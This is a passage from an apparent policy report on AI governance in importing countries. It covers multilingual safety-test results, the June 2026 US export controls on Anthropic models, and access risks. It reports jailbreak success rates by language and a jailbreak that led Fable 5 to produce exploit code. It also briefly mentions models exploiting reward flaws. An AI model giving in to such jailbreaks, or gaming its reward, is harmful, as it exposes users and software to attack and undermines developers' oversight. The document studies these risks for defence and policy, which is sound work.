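Singapore and Japan know the laboratories' methods well but have not made them compulsory. Schwab and colleagues found that both countries have economy-wide provisions in all four areas studied, from risk assessment to incident reporting. Japan has no binding law in any of these areas. Its 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and adoption, and carries no penalties. Singapore does not legally require risk assessments for general-purpose models or evaluations by their developers.

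Both countries have public institutes that work on frontier safety, and Singapore has helped to organise joint tests of models. Singapore's main advantage may be that American and Chinese researchers will both attend its meetings. A strict law in such a small market might only persuade companies to release their models elsewhere, whereas a good testing method can spread to every market. Schwab and colleagues cite some analysts who expect this to happen, with voluntary commitments gradually becoming shared standards that companies can't easily ignore.

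But voluntary rules often leave governments poorly informed. Across all twenty jurisdictions, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority, so a company can follow the guidance and still be the only party that knows what it found.

### What researchers agreed on in Singapore

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, came out of a two-day meeting that Singapore hosted in May. People from 13 countries attended the meeting, and more than 100 people contributed to the paper. The contributors included staff from the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, an Indian official, and company researchers.

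The contributors set priorities in seven policy areas. Four are similar to those in a laboratory's safety framework: cyberattacks, biological and chemical security, open-weight models, and loss of control. The other three are closer to the concerns of importing governments: child safety and sexual deepfakes, mental health and consumer protection, and the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

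Their case for cooperation rests on mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information because a crash damages confidence in both. Similarly, a developer or a country can share some safety research without giving up much advantage. This reasoning applies to importers too.

The contributors wrote that the science of preventing sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse is fairly mature, and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption by companies, and safeguards that users can strip out. So for one of the harms that Asian governments regulate most readily, better enforcement of existing methods may matter more than new research. The contributors distinguished this from biological misuse, where researchers are still working out how much a model helps an attacker.

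The interests of importers and the safety concerns of laboratories conflict most directly over open-weight models. Vaishnaw calls responsible openness essential, and Vietnam's plans for national infrastructure depend partly on models it can run domestically. The consensus acknowledges these benefits but warns that open-weight models are involved in many cases of misuse. Its proposed research offers a possible compromise. If developers could filter dangerous material out of the training data, or make a model reliably forget it, importers could keep the model without gaining the ability to build a weapon. Filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but the consensus still lists reliable forgetting as an open problem.

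The agreement covers only technical research, so it doesn't settle who should pay for safety or what a government with few experts should do first. Job losses and access to computing power are not among its seven areas. The planning was less balanced than the attendance. Five of the fourteen steering committee members had affiliations in China, four in the United States, three in Singapore and two in Canada. None had affiliations in India, Japan or South Korea.

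### What the Asian importers share

The table compares the four approaches as they stood in late 2026.

| | Do duties bind? | Who has duties or receives advice | Risks that come first | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | No | Governments, and companies that develop or use AI | Mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud | Not among the six risks |
| India | Only under existing laws and the 2026 platform rules | Mostly deployers and platforms | Deepfakes and other malicious use, then bias | Loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons |
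| Vietnam | Yes, with transition periods | Mostly providers and deployers | Harm to life, health and rights, then deception | General references to national security |
| South Korea | Yes, with fines on hold | Developers and deployers | High-impact uses and advanced systems | A trigger based on training computation |

Deepfakes are the clearest common concern. All four approaches address them, and India, Vietnam and South Korea have written binding rules on synthetic content. Fraud usually appears as a reason to worry about deepfakes. ASEAN groups the two together, and India wants to train police to investigate crimes that use AI. African and Latin American governments share this concern, so it probably has little to do with the size of a country's AI industry.

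India and Vietnam put the clearest emphasis on local languages and computing power. India is developing multilingual and voice-based services for people who can't easily use AI in English, and Vietnamese law makes language models a priority. Both governments also want domestic computing power. They treat access and safety as parts of the same problem, because a country can do little to test or adapt a model it can't run.

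A domestic AI industry has a more visible effect on copyright policy. India has start-ups that need training data, and the state partly owns some of them. India's committee favoured letting developers mine text and data for training, provided the law also protects rights holders. Japan and Singapore already allow such mining to some extent. Brazil's Senate, which heard from famous musicians, voted to make developers pay rights holders.

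Having an AI industry does not determine whether a country chooses binding rules. South Korea and India both support domestic developers, yet only South Korea has passed an AI law. Vietnam has a much smaller industry than Japan and far stricter rules. The three governments with national developers, or plans for them, all put little regulatory pressure on those developers. South Korea's threshold is higher than anything its companies have trained, Vietnam largely regulates systems rather than models, and India relies on voluntary measures. South Korea's approach may be the hardest to maintain, because a Korean company that catches up with the frontier will also cross the threshold.

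## Whether safety tests carry over to other languages and settings

Most importing governments depend on safety tests that a developer or a foreign safety institute ran, usually in English. A hospital in Hanoi or Nairobi has to assume that the results hold there too. Ireri and colleagues describe this as a problem of portability, because a system that passes in one setting may mislead or harm people in another.

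Sometimes a safety test result doesn't carry over because the model behaves differently. It may refuse dangerous requests less reliably, or make more mistakes, in a language it learned from little text. A model can also behave exactly as it did in the test and still do more damage, because the power fails or nobody is on duty to catch its error. Native speakers can check a model's refusals from anywhere in the world, but predicting how the model will affect a clinic without reliable electricity requires knowledge of how that clinic works.

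### Refusals in African languages

Developers mostly use English examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier research in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of digital text, but by only 20% in languages with little. This is probably because the internal patterns that trigger a refusal in English activate unreliably, or not at all, when the same request is made in Igbo.

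*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports measurements of those patterns in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili. In most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the refusal signal they had in English. The practical danger depends on what the models write, because a weak signal inside a model is not the same as a harmful answer.

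In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Kiswahili and Yoruba, each of which has more than 10 million speakers. They used up to 986 prompts per language, most of them harmful, on subjects such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Some prompts were translated from a standard English test, and others concerned African institutions and conflicts. GPT-4.1 sorted the models' answers into harmful answers, refusals, and off-target answers that neither helped nor refused, often because the model had not understood the request. The table gives percentages of answers.

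| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 38 | 56 | 18 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 24 | 79 | 61 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 9 | 91 | 83 | 8 |
| Grok 3 | 33 | 32 | 59 | 46 | 23 |
| Grok 4 | 23 | 9 | 72 | 79 | 12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18 | 12 | 79 | 78 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 2 | 76 | 54 | 44 |
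| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 33 | 81 | 43 | 24 |

The gap between OpenAI models' refusal rates in English and in African languages fell from 38 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to 18 with GPT-4o and 8 with GPT-5.2. xAI's Grok 4.3 refused about equally often in English and in African languages, and gave fewer harmful answers in African languages.

Newer models aren't always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, came out more than a year after GPT-4o but did worse in African languages. It refused about half as often in those languages as in English and gave harmful answers more than twice as often.

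A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading, because the model may have misunderstood the prompts. GPT-3.5 looks about as safe in African languages as in English, but only because 44% of its answers were off-target. GPT-4o understood more, and it gave harmful answers more often in African languages than in English. Better comprehension therefore removes an accidental safeguard, which the developer has to replace with a deliberate one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are harder to interpret. It also gave off-target answers to 22% of the English prompts, so some of its off-target answers were probably evasive rather than confused.

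*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the same effect in older models. The study, from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Attacks on Aya 101, a model trained explicitly on African languages, succeeded 60% of the time in English. In Yoruba, its comprehension rate was 28%, which made its safeguards look better than they were. GPT-4o Mini had the largest safety gap, with attacks succeeding 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English.

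AI judges are also less reliable in these languages. When native speakers checked 1,500 answers for Akinode and colleagues, they agreed with the judge less often in lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts. Small differences in the table may therefore mean little.

The United Nations panel is more pessimistic about progress, reporting that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". But it cites two surveys of research on social and gender bias and a list of research questions, none of which repeats a test of refusals over time. *TukaBench* compares successive models, which makes it better evidence on whether gaps in refusals are narrowing, although it predates OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

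### The safety institutes' joint test

Government testing bodies have compared a wider range of languages. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts per language. Singapore's institute led the exercise and ran the main tests, while Kenya's assessed the Kiswahili answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attacks on a model's safeguards.

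People judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15% of English, but the differences were larger for some kinds of prompt, and safeguards against attacks were weakest.

| Language | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Kiswahili | About half the answers to attacks were acceptable for at least one model. Some answers mixed in English, invented facts, or gave partial instructions before refusing. |
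| Japanese | Attacks on one model succeeded 64% of the time, against 26% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. |
| Korean | About half the answers to attacks were acceptable for at least one model. The Korean was fluent but often vague about local matters. |
| French | Average results were within about 1 point of English, but 8 to 10 points worse against attacks. |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, the Farsi answer was unacceptable and the English one acceptable. Refusals were often indirect. |
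| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers were about as common as in English, but the models rarely replied fully in Cantonese. |
| Telugu | Some answers were meaningless or switched into English. |
| Malay and Mandarin | Models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. |

The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain these results. Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili, yet the models did badly against attacks in both. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, one by about 8 points and the other by 14. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category, so a Kenyan hospital's choice of model could matter more than the language its patients speak.

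Automated scoring missed many failures. Japan's team compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 400 answers from each model. Of the answers the reviewers found unacceptable, the judge accepted 40 of 81 from one model and 19 of 30 from the other, which is more than half overall. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have increased their agreement with it.

The exercise is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now, because both models date from 2024 and the testing took place by early 2025, mostly in single runs with few reviewers.

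The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade in other languages, particularly lower-resource ones. The paper's focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons fills a gap, because the public tests in African languages mostly concern more ordinary crime and abuse. *TukaBench*, for example, has categories for physical harm and malware but none specifically for biological weapons. A model that helps with fraud in Hausa may still have a separate classifier that blocks requests about weapons, and these tests don't show whether that classifier works in Hausa.

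Translating an English test also can't reveal a danger that its designers never considered. *AfriGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for African languages, notes that preset categories of harm may not fit every culture. The UN panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. A fraud test designed around credit cards could easily miss it. In *TukaBench*, models refused least often when translators had adapted the prompts to African settings.

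### Medical translation and advice

For a health ministry, wrong answers may matter more than failures to refuse harmful requests. Orembo's example of "antibiotics" turning into "insecticides" comes from machine translation involving Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The mistranslated sentence read, "You have been given intravenous insecticides." Machine translation also turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes".

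The UN panel took these errors from research on machine translation in healthcare, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025. The research was about the written instructions that patients with limited English receive when they leave hospital. The example is therefore good evidence that translation software can be dangerous in Tigrinya, but weaker evidence of whether a chatbot would give sound medical advice in Kiswahili.

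Results from Rwanda are more encouraging. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. They compared answers from five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with answers from local clinicians. They concluded that the models gave better advice than the clinicians, even in a low-resource language. But they tested single questions and answers rather than conversations, and did not show that the models' advice would improve patients' health.

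The two findings are compatible, because "low-resource" covers very different languages and tasks. Local adaptation may also help. The UN panel reports that an AI assistant in one national health app was 93% accurate in initial patient assessments, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. A ministry needs results for its own language and task, because it can't reliably infer them from a good score in English or a frightening example from Tigrinya.

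### When the setting turns an error into a disaster

Ireri and colleagues want evaluators to look beyond the model. They treat risk as a combination of hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do damage) and exposure (the extent of contact between the two).

Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but failed in much of Africa, where health systems were weaker and the disease affected larger areas. The strategy addressed the hazard, which was the same everywhere, but didn't account for these differences.

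The same reasoning applies to AI in clinics. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal coverage.

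Suppose an AI clinical assistant occasionally recommends a dangerous dose. A pharmacist in a well-staffed hospital would probably notice, but in a clinic with one overworked nurse, the mistake may reach the patient, and it could recur in hundreds of other clinics. A test of the model alone would give the same results for both settings.

Ireri and colleagues reserve the term "severe AI risk" for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people over a period of months, or causes economic damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. They would also count hundreds of casualties within weeks. The harm must also be of a kind that would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI (amplification), and it must arrive quickly enough to seem like a break from what came before (suddenness).

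The casualty figures are based on recent African catastrophes. The violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people in five months, and attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum in November 2020 killed hundreds in about a day.

These tests adapt the laboratories' idea of catastrophe to African conditions, but they still exclude much of what African governments worry about. Ireri and colleagues would treat 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a societal impact, not a severe risk. The Nairobi chatbot's 200 victims over a year would not count as a severe risk either, although a health ministry would consider both cases safety problems.

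Amplification would also be hard to establish in the clinics. Patients already die because there are too few staff, and an AI tool might prevent more deaths than it causes. An evaluator would need to estimate what would have happened without the tool, which requires health data that many clinics don't have. Ireri and colleagues offer a way to search for disasters of this kind but don't claim that one has happened. They acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to entirely new kinds of danger.

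One method Ireri and colleagues suggest is to identify every safeguard that should stop an error and work out how each could fail. A slow internet connection might prevent a supervisor from stopping an AI agent, or a power cut might disable an early-warning system. Designers would then need a system that stays safe when nobody can intervene. They also suggest pairing AI experts, who can estimate what a model can do, with local specialists in health or conflict, who can judge the consequences. Those consequences can reach people who never use AI. Where few people are online, AI-written incitement could still spread by radio, text message or word of mouth.

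### What 5% of GDP means in practice

Ireri and colleagues differ most from the laboratories on the economic threshold. The table uses their GDP figures, and its last column shows how long each economy would take to produce $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | Time to produce $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | About 243 years |
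| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | About 18 months |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | About three weeks |

In São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, a $41 million loss would meet the proposed threshold, even though it is only about 1/24 of California's $1 billion and about 1/4,900 of $200 billion.

Kenya's threshold of $6.5 billion is about 1/31 of $200 billion, but more than six times California's threshold. A threshold of 5% of GDP is stricter than California's only for economies smaller than $20 billion, and it is more lenient than $200 billion for economies larger than $4 trillion, such as that of the United States. A developer that adopted the relative threshold should therefore use it alongside an absolute one and act on whichever is lower.

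That would be difficult for a company that sells one model worldwide. If it applied the strictest national threshold everywhere, a $41 million fraud in a rich country could count as a catastrophe. Otherwise, it would have to assess losses country by country, which requires knowing where people use its model and for what. Ireri and colleagues accept that the exact percentage is debatable. They chose 5% because a country could probably recover from a loss of that size, but it is still large enough to exclude ordinary setbacks.

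They scale amounts of money to the size of the country, but not numbers of deaths. This is defensible because a life matters equally everywhere, though a few thousand deaths would be a far greater shock to São Tomé and Príncipe than to Nigeria.

### Does each region need its own tests?

Ireri and colleagues also concluded that Africa probably would not produce its own forms of misalignment. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar designs, so a model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward will do so in Lagos as well as in London.

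African languages, values and living conditions make up a small part of what most models learn from, but Ireri and colleagues argue that they belong to the same broad range of human behaviour as the rest of the data. They conclude that unfamiliar conditions in Africa are more likely to expose weaknesses a model already has than to create new ones. They did not test this argument with experiments.

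If they are right, African researchers don't need a separate science of alignment, and a fix for a failure found in Kenya should help users elsewhere. But tests in California may not be enough, because a weakness may exist in every copy of a model and still appear only in Hausa, or only when local data are scarce. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to support tests in Africa, which could reveal faults that affect all their customers.

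How local a test must be depends on what it measures. Canada's safety institute assessed the Farsi and Cantonese answers in the joint test, which shows that a country can test languages spoken mainly elsewhere. But the Cantonese reviewer judged answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, so a prompt about *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violations as intended.

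Tests of harm in clinics or power grids need more local knowledge, but grouping them by region may be a mistake. Ireri and colleagues expect similar problems wherever evaluations fail to reflect local conditions. A rural clinic in Kenya may have more in common with one in Bolivia than with a private hospital in Nairobi. Evaluators on different continents could share a test designed for clinics with unreliable power and few staff, and have local speakers and health workers adapt it.

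## What importers lose when access to a model is cut

A hospital that has tested an imported model in its own language can still lose access overnight if the model runs on a foreign company's servers. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly this can happen when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from the company's two newest models.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

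Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and one other model for everyone. The rest of its models kept working.

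| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Selected US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

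Both uses were new. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers doubt it already has that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

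The government cited national security but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. But White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak exposed Mythos-level hacking abilities and that Anthropic had first been asked to fix or withdraw the model, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from the Australian think tank ASPI.

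The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for current and future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

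None of the three commitments concerns foreign users. The US government was trying to keep a dangerous capability away from its adversaries, and it had no duty to consider whether a clinic or bank abroad needed the model. Those users experienced the American safety measure as an outage. Any power to recall a dangerous model quickly creates this risk, though notice periods and exemptions for essential services could reduce it.

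### Effects outside the United States

The immediate disruption was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few organisations could have depended on it. But many governments drew lessons about future cuts. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

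India's response was among the most concrete. Some Indian organisations had gained access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, days before the order, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). In July, the IT ministry was still negotiating for access to Mythos 5. In February, India had joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on technology supply chains, but membership did not exempt it from the order.

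The ministry decided not to wait, and India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, set up a "war room" and an isolated environment for testing critical code with other models (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, IANS, 2026). The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, also encouraged departments to reserve at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity.

It is less clear how good the substitute is. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Krishnan as saying the other models were 60–70% as capable as Mythos, but *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing. These are different claims, and the second would leave 30–40% of the testing undone.

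Singapore's government was calmer. In a written answer to parliament on 7 July, its digital ministry said frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small share of demand (MDDI, 2026). The ministry expected export controls to keep affecting access and planned to work with several providers.

African governments learned of the order from the news, according to Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. She found little dependence on these particular models, but argues that African institutions would have less to fall back on than European ones because they have little capital, research capacity or AI infrastructure.

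Trade with the United States may also make it harder for Latin American governments to change suppliers. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, finds that developing countries in the region send a disproportionate share of their exports to the United States. It argues that this kind of dependence can influence a government's choice of technology even if nobody makes a threat. A Latin American government that lost access to American models might therefore still hesitate to replace them with Chinese ones.

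### Were importers less able to defend themselves?

Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Organisations without it may miss flaws that others can repair. Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, most of them before Mythos 5 existed. ASPI reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts urged the US government to lift its order, arguing that the order could weaken defenders.

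In Anthropic's own tests, however, several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same exploit as Fable 5 had for Amazon. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was harmless. The tests also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't show that weaker models can find everything that Mythos 5 can.

The 200 institutions in 15 countries that had access to Mythos Preview presumably kept it, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. So the 18 days of controls probably did little damage to foreign cyber defences. The longer wait for Mythos 5 may have mattered more. American operators of critical infrastructure started to regain access on 26 June. *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that CERT-In did not get access to a Mythos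 model until around early October. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by four months, which is about as long as that delay. If the same lag applies to hacking, attackers could have had a comparable open-weight model by the time India's defenders got access to Mythos.

India still benefited indirectly, because Glasswing members such as Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation protect users everywhere when they fix widely used software. But they have less reason to check code that only an Indian tax office or hospital network uses. So importers were probably somewhat less protected than they could have been, especially in their own national systems. These accounts include no example of an attack that succeeded because of the order.

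### Other ways to limit access

Governments and companies can also restrict access before a model reaches its users. The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips since 2018. In January 2025, it announced a system that would have sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration scrapped it that May. China also has some leverage through its export controls on rare earths and the technology for processing them.

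A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends chip controls to remote computing. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, may now have to choose between Chinese customers and easy access to American chips.

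The rule could also hurt importers that have never rented out chips. Many of them use Chinese open-weight models. The Business Times (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this computing power entirely. The US government could thus slow improvements to the models that importers would turn to if it cut off their access to American ones.

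Users can lose a model because they can't afford it, even if no one orders access cut off. A school that pays for each query may have to stop using the model when its budget runs out or its currency falls. *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (Axios, 2026) reports that World Bank economists warn the poorest countries are entering the AI era with heavy debts and little capacity to build infrastructure.

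Developers also release some powerful models in stages, which lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can use the same tools. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. Staged release makes sense for cybersecurity, but it makes an importer's safety depend on when its hospitals and power companies get access. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June. Most importers are not in the G7, so they would need some other way to qualify.

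### National models and shared computing

Sovereign AI, a state's effort to control some or all of the chips, data centres, data and models it depends on, looks like the most direct protection, but it is extremely expensive. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a European package, announced shortly before the June order, that aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. That is nearly four times Kenya's annual GDP, and the European Commission had not confirmed how to finance it.

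Borrowing at anything like that scale would be reckless for most importers. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development), Grigorian (2026) argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies. He sees improving governance and helping businesses use AI productively as more affordable opportunities.

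*AI's Political Impact* calls the pursuit of AI sovereignty a potential "development trap". AI becomes cheaper at scale, so costs rise when each country builds its own version of everything. Governments may spend money needed for health and education yet still depend on foreign hardware. They can also face local opposition, as in the Malaysian state of Johor, where residents have objected to the rapid growth of data centres.

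India and the United Arab Emirates offer an example of a cheaper approach. In February 2026, the Emirati company G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Joshi (2026) notes that the system will follow Indian rules and keep its data in India. She considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most countries, but thinks they can manage their dependence instead of accepting it on any terms.

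The deal moves part of the dependence from models to chips, but this can be an improvement. A government can probably keep using an installed machine for years if its supplier refuses to sell the next one, whereas a company can shut off a remote model in minutes. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, similarly argues that owning an African model replaces the risk of losing today's system with the risk of missing the next advance.

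Local hardware doesn't fully protect importers from losing access either. Abdillahi notes that US export controls generally apply to the technology and the company rather than the location, so an order could cover an American company's servers in Africa. A locally owned machine running a locally stored model would be harder to shut down.

Several countries could share the cost. The African Union's strategy prioritizes computing infrastructure, and a German member of the European Parliament has proposed a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Shared computing makes most sense for training and testing models that no member could afford alone. But Abdillahi estimates that building African capacity could take five to ten years, and members would have to agree on how to allocate computing time in an emergency. She considers collective negotiation over access more urgent because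 governments can begin it now.

### Using several suppliers

A second supplier is cheaper than a national model, but it has to be independent of the first. A bank that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI is protected if one company has a technical failure, but the US government can restrict both. To guard against that, the bank needs a supplier from another country or a model it can run itself.

Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that China, India and the Gulf states are giving countries in the Global South new choices of supplier. These suppliers are not fully independent of the major powers. The Indian supercomputer, for example, uses American chips.

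Politics may narrow the choice further. Kazakhstan has attracted both American and Chinese investment, but Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.' As the U.S. and China divide the world* (2026) describes its position as "very precarious". The US government has drafted a letter telling dozens of countries that they can't join its AI coalition if they also sign up to China's framework, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026). Global Times, which published that article, is Chinese state media and strongly critical of the plan.

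Switching also costs money, because a hospital must test a replacement, adapt its software and perhaps obtain new regulatory approval. If it does this only after losing its main model, patients may have to wait. A backup that staff have already tested in the local language would add to yearly costs but could take over much sooner.

### What open-weight models gain and lose

For most uses, open-weight models are an importer's best protection against losing access, because nobody can revoke a copy the importer already has. They were popular in India even before the June order. The mobile app from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including India and Brazil, soon after its release, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). But the app runs on DeepSeek's servers, so its users depend on China much as Claude's users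 depend on the United States. Only those who run the model on servers they control are protected if access is cut.

Gupta reports that after the order, Indian companies increasingly considered Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. By November, Sarvam, a state-supported Indian developer, planned to offer a service for running open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe the resulting debate over whether a company with subsidised computing power should build its business on foreign models.

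Open-weight models still need chips or a cloud provider, and their developers may stop publishing new versions. Chinese models can also carry content restrictions that suit the Chinese state. An importer can retrain a model to remove some of these, but it needs skilled staff to find them first. Still, for a health chatbot or a translation service, a slightly older model that keeps working may be better than a superior one that the importer could lose access to. The case for open-weight models is weaker in cyber defence, where a model a few months behind could miss a flaw that a newer one would find.

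The greatest drawback of open-weight models is that nobody can recall a dangerous one. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Users could not refuse the update because every request to Fable 5 passes through systems that Anthropic controls or works with. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, attackers could have kept the old version and removed its safeguards. The US government could not have cut off access, and importers would have been among the potential victims.

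An importing government can recover part of this ability at home. It can require public hospitals and banks to run open-weight models behind filters that it can update, and it can order them to stop using a version that proves dangerous, though it cannot reach copies held by criminals or users abroad. Even a domestic recall would require a record of which institutions run which models, and a tested replacement so that the recall doesn't cause the kind of outage the government was trying to avoid.

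## Explanations for the difference, compared

Countries that import frontier AI also face the risk of AI-enabled pandemics and large cyberattacks, but most of their strategies put disinformation, jobs and privacy first. At least six explanations are possible, and each implies a prediction that evidence could contradict.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Scarce resources | Richer and better-equipped importers pay more attention to severe risks. |
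| Little power over how models are built | Importers with more influence over developers pay more attention to severe risks, whatever their income. |
| Different exposure to harm | Governments put first the harms that hurt their own people most. |
| Visible victims | Harms with identifiable victims get binding rules first, in rich and poor countries alike. |
| Companies, donors and templates | Governments with the same advisers, funders or model texts set similar priorities. |
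| Beliefs about AI's pace | Governments that expect rapid progress prepare more for severe risks. |

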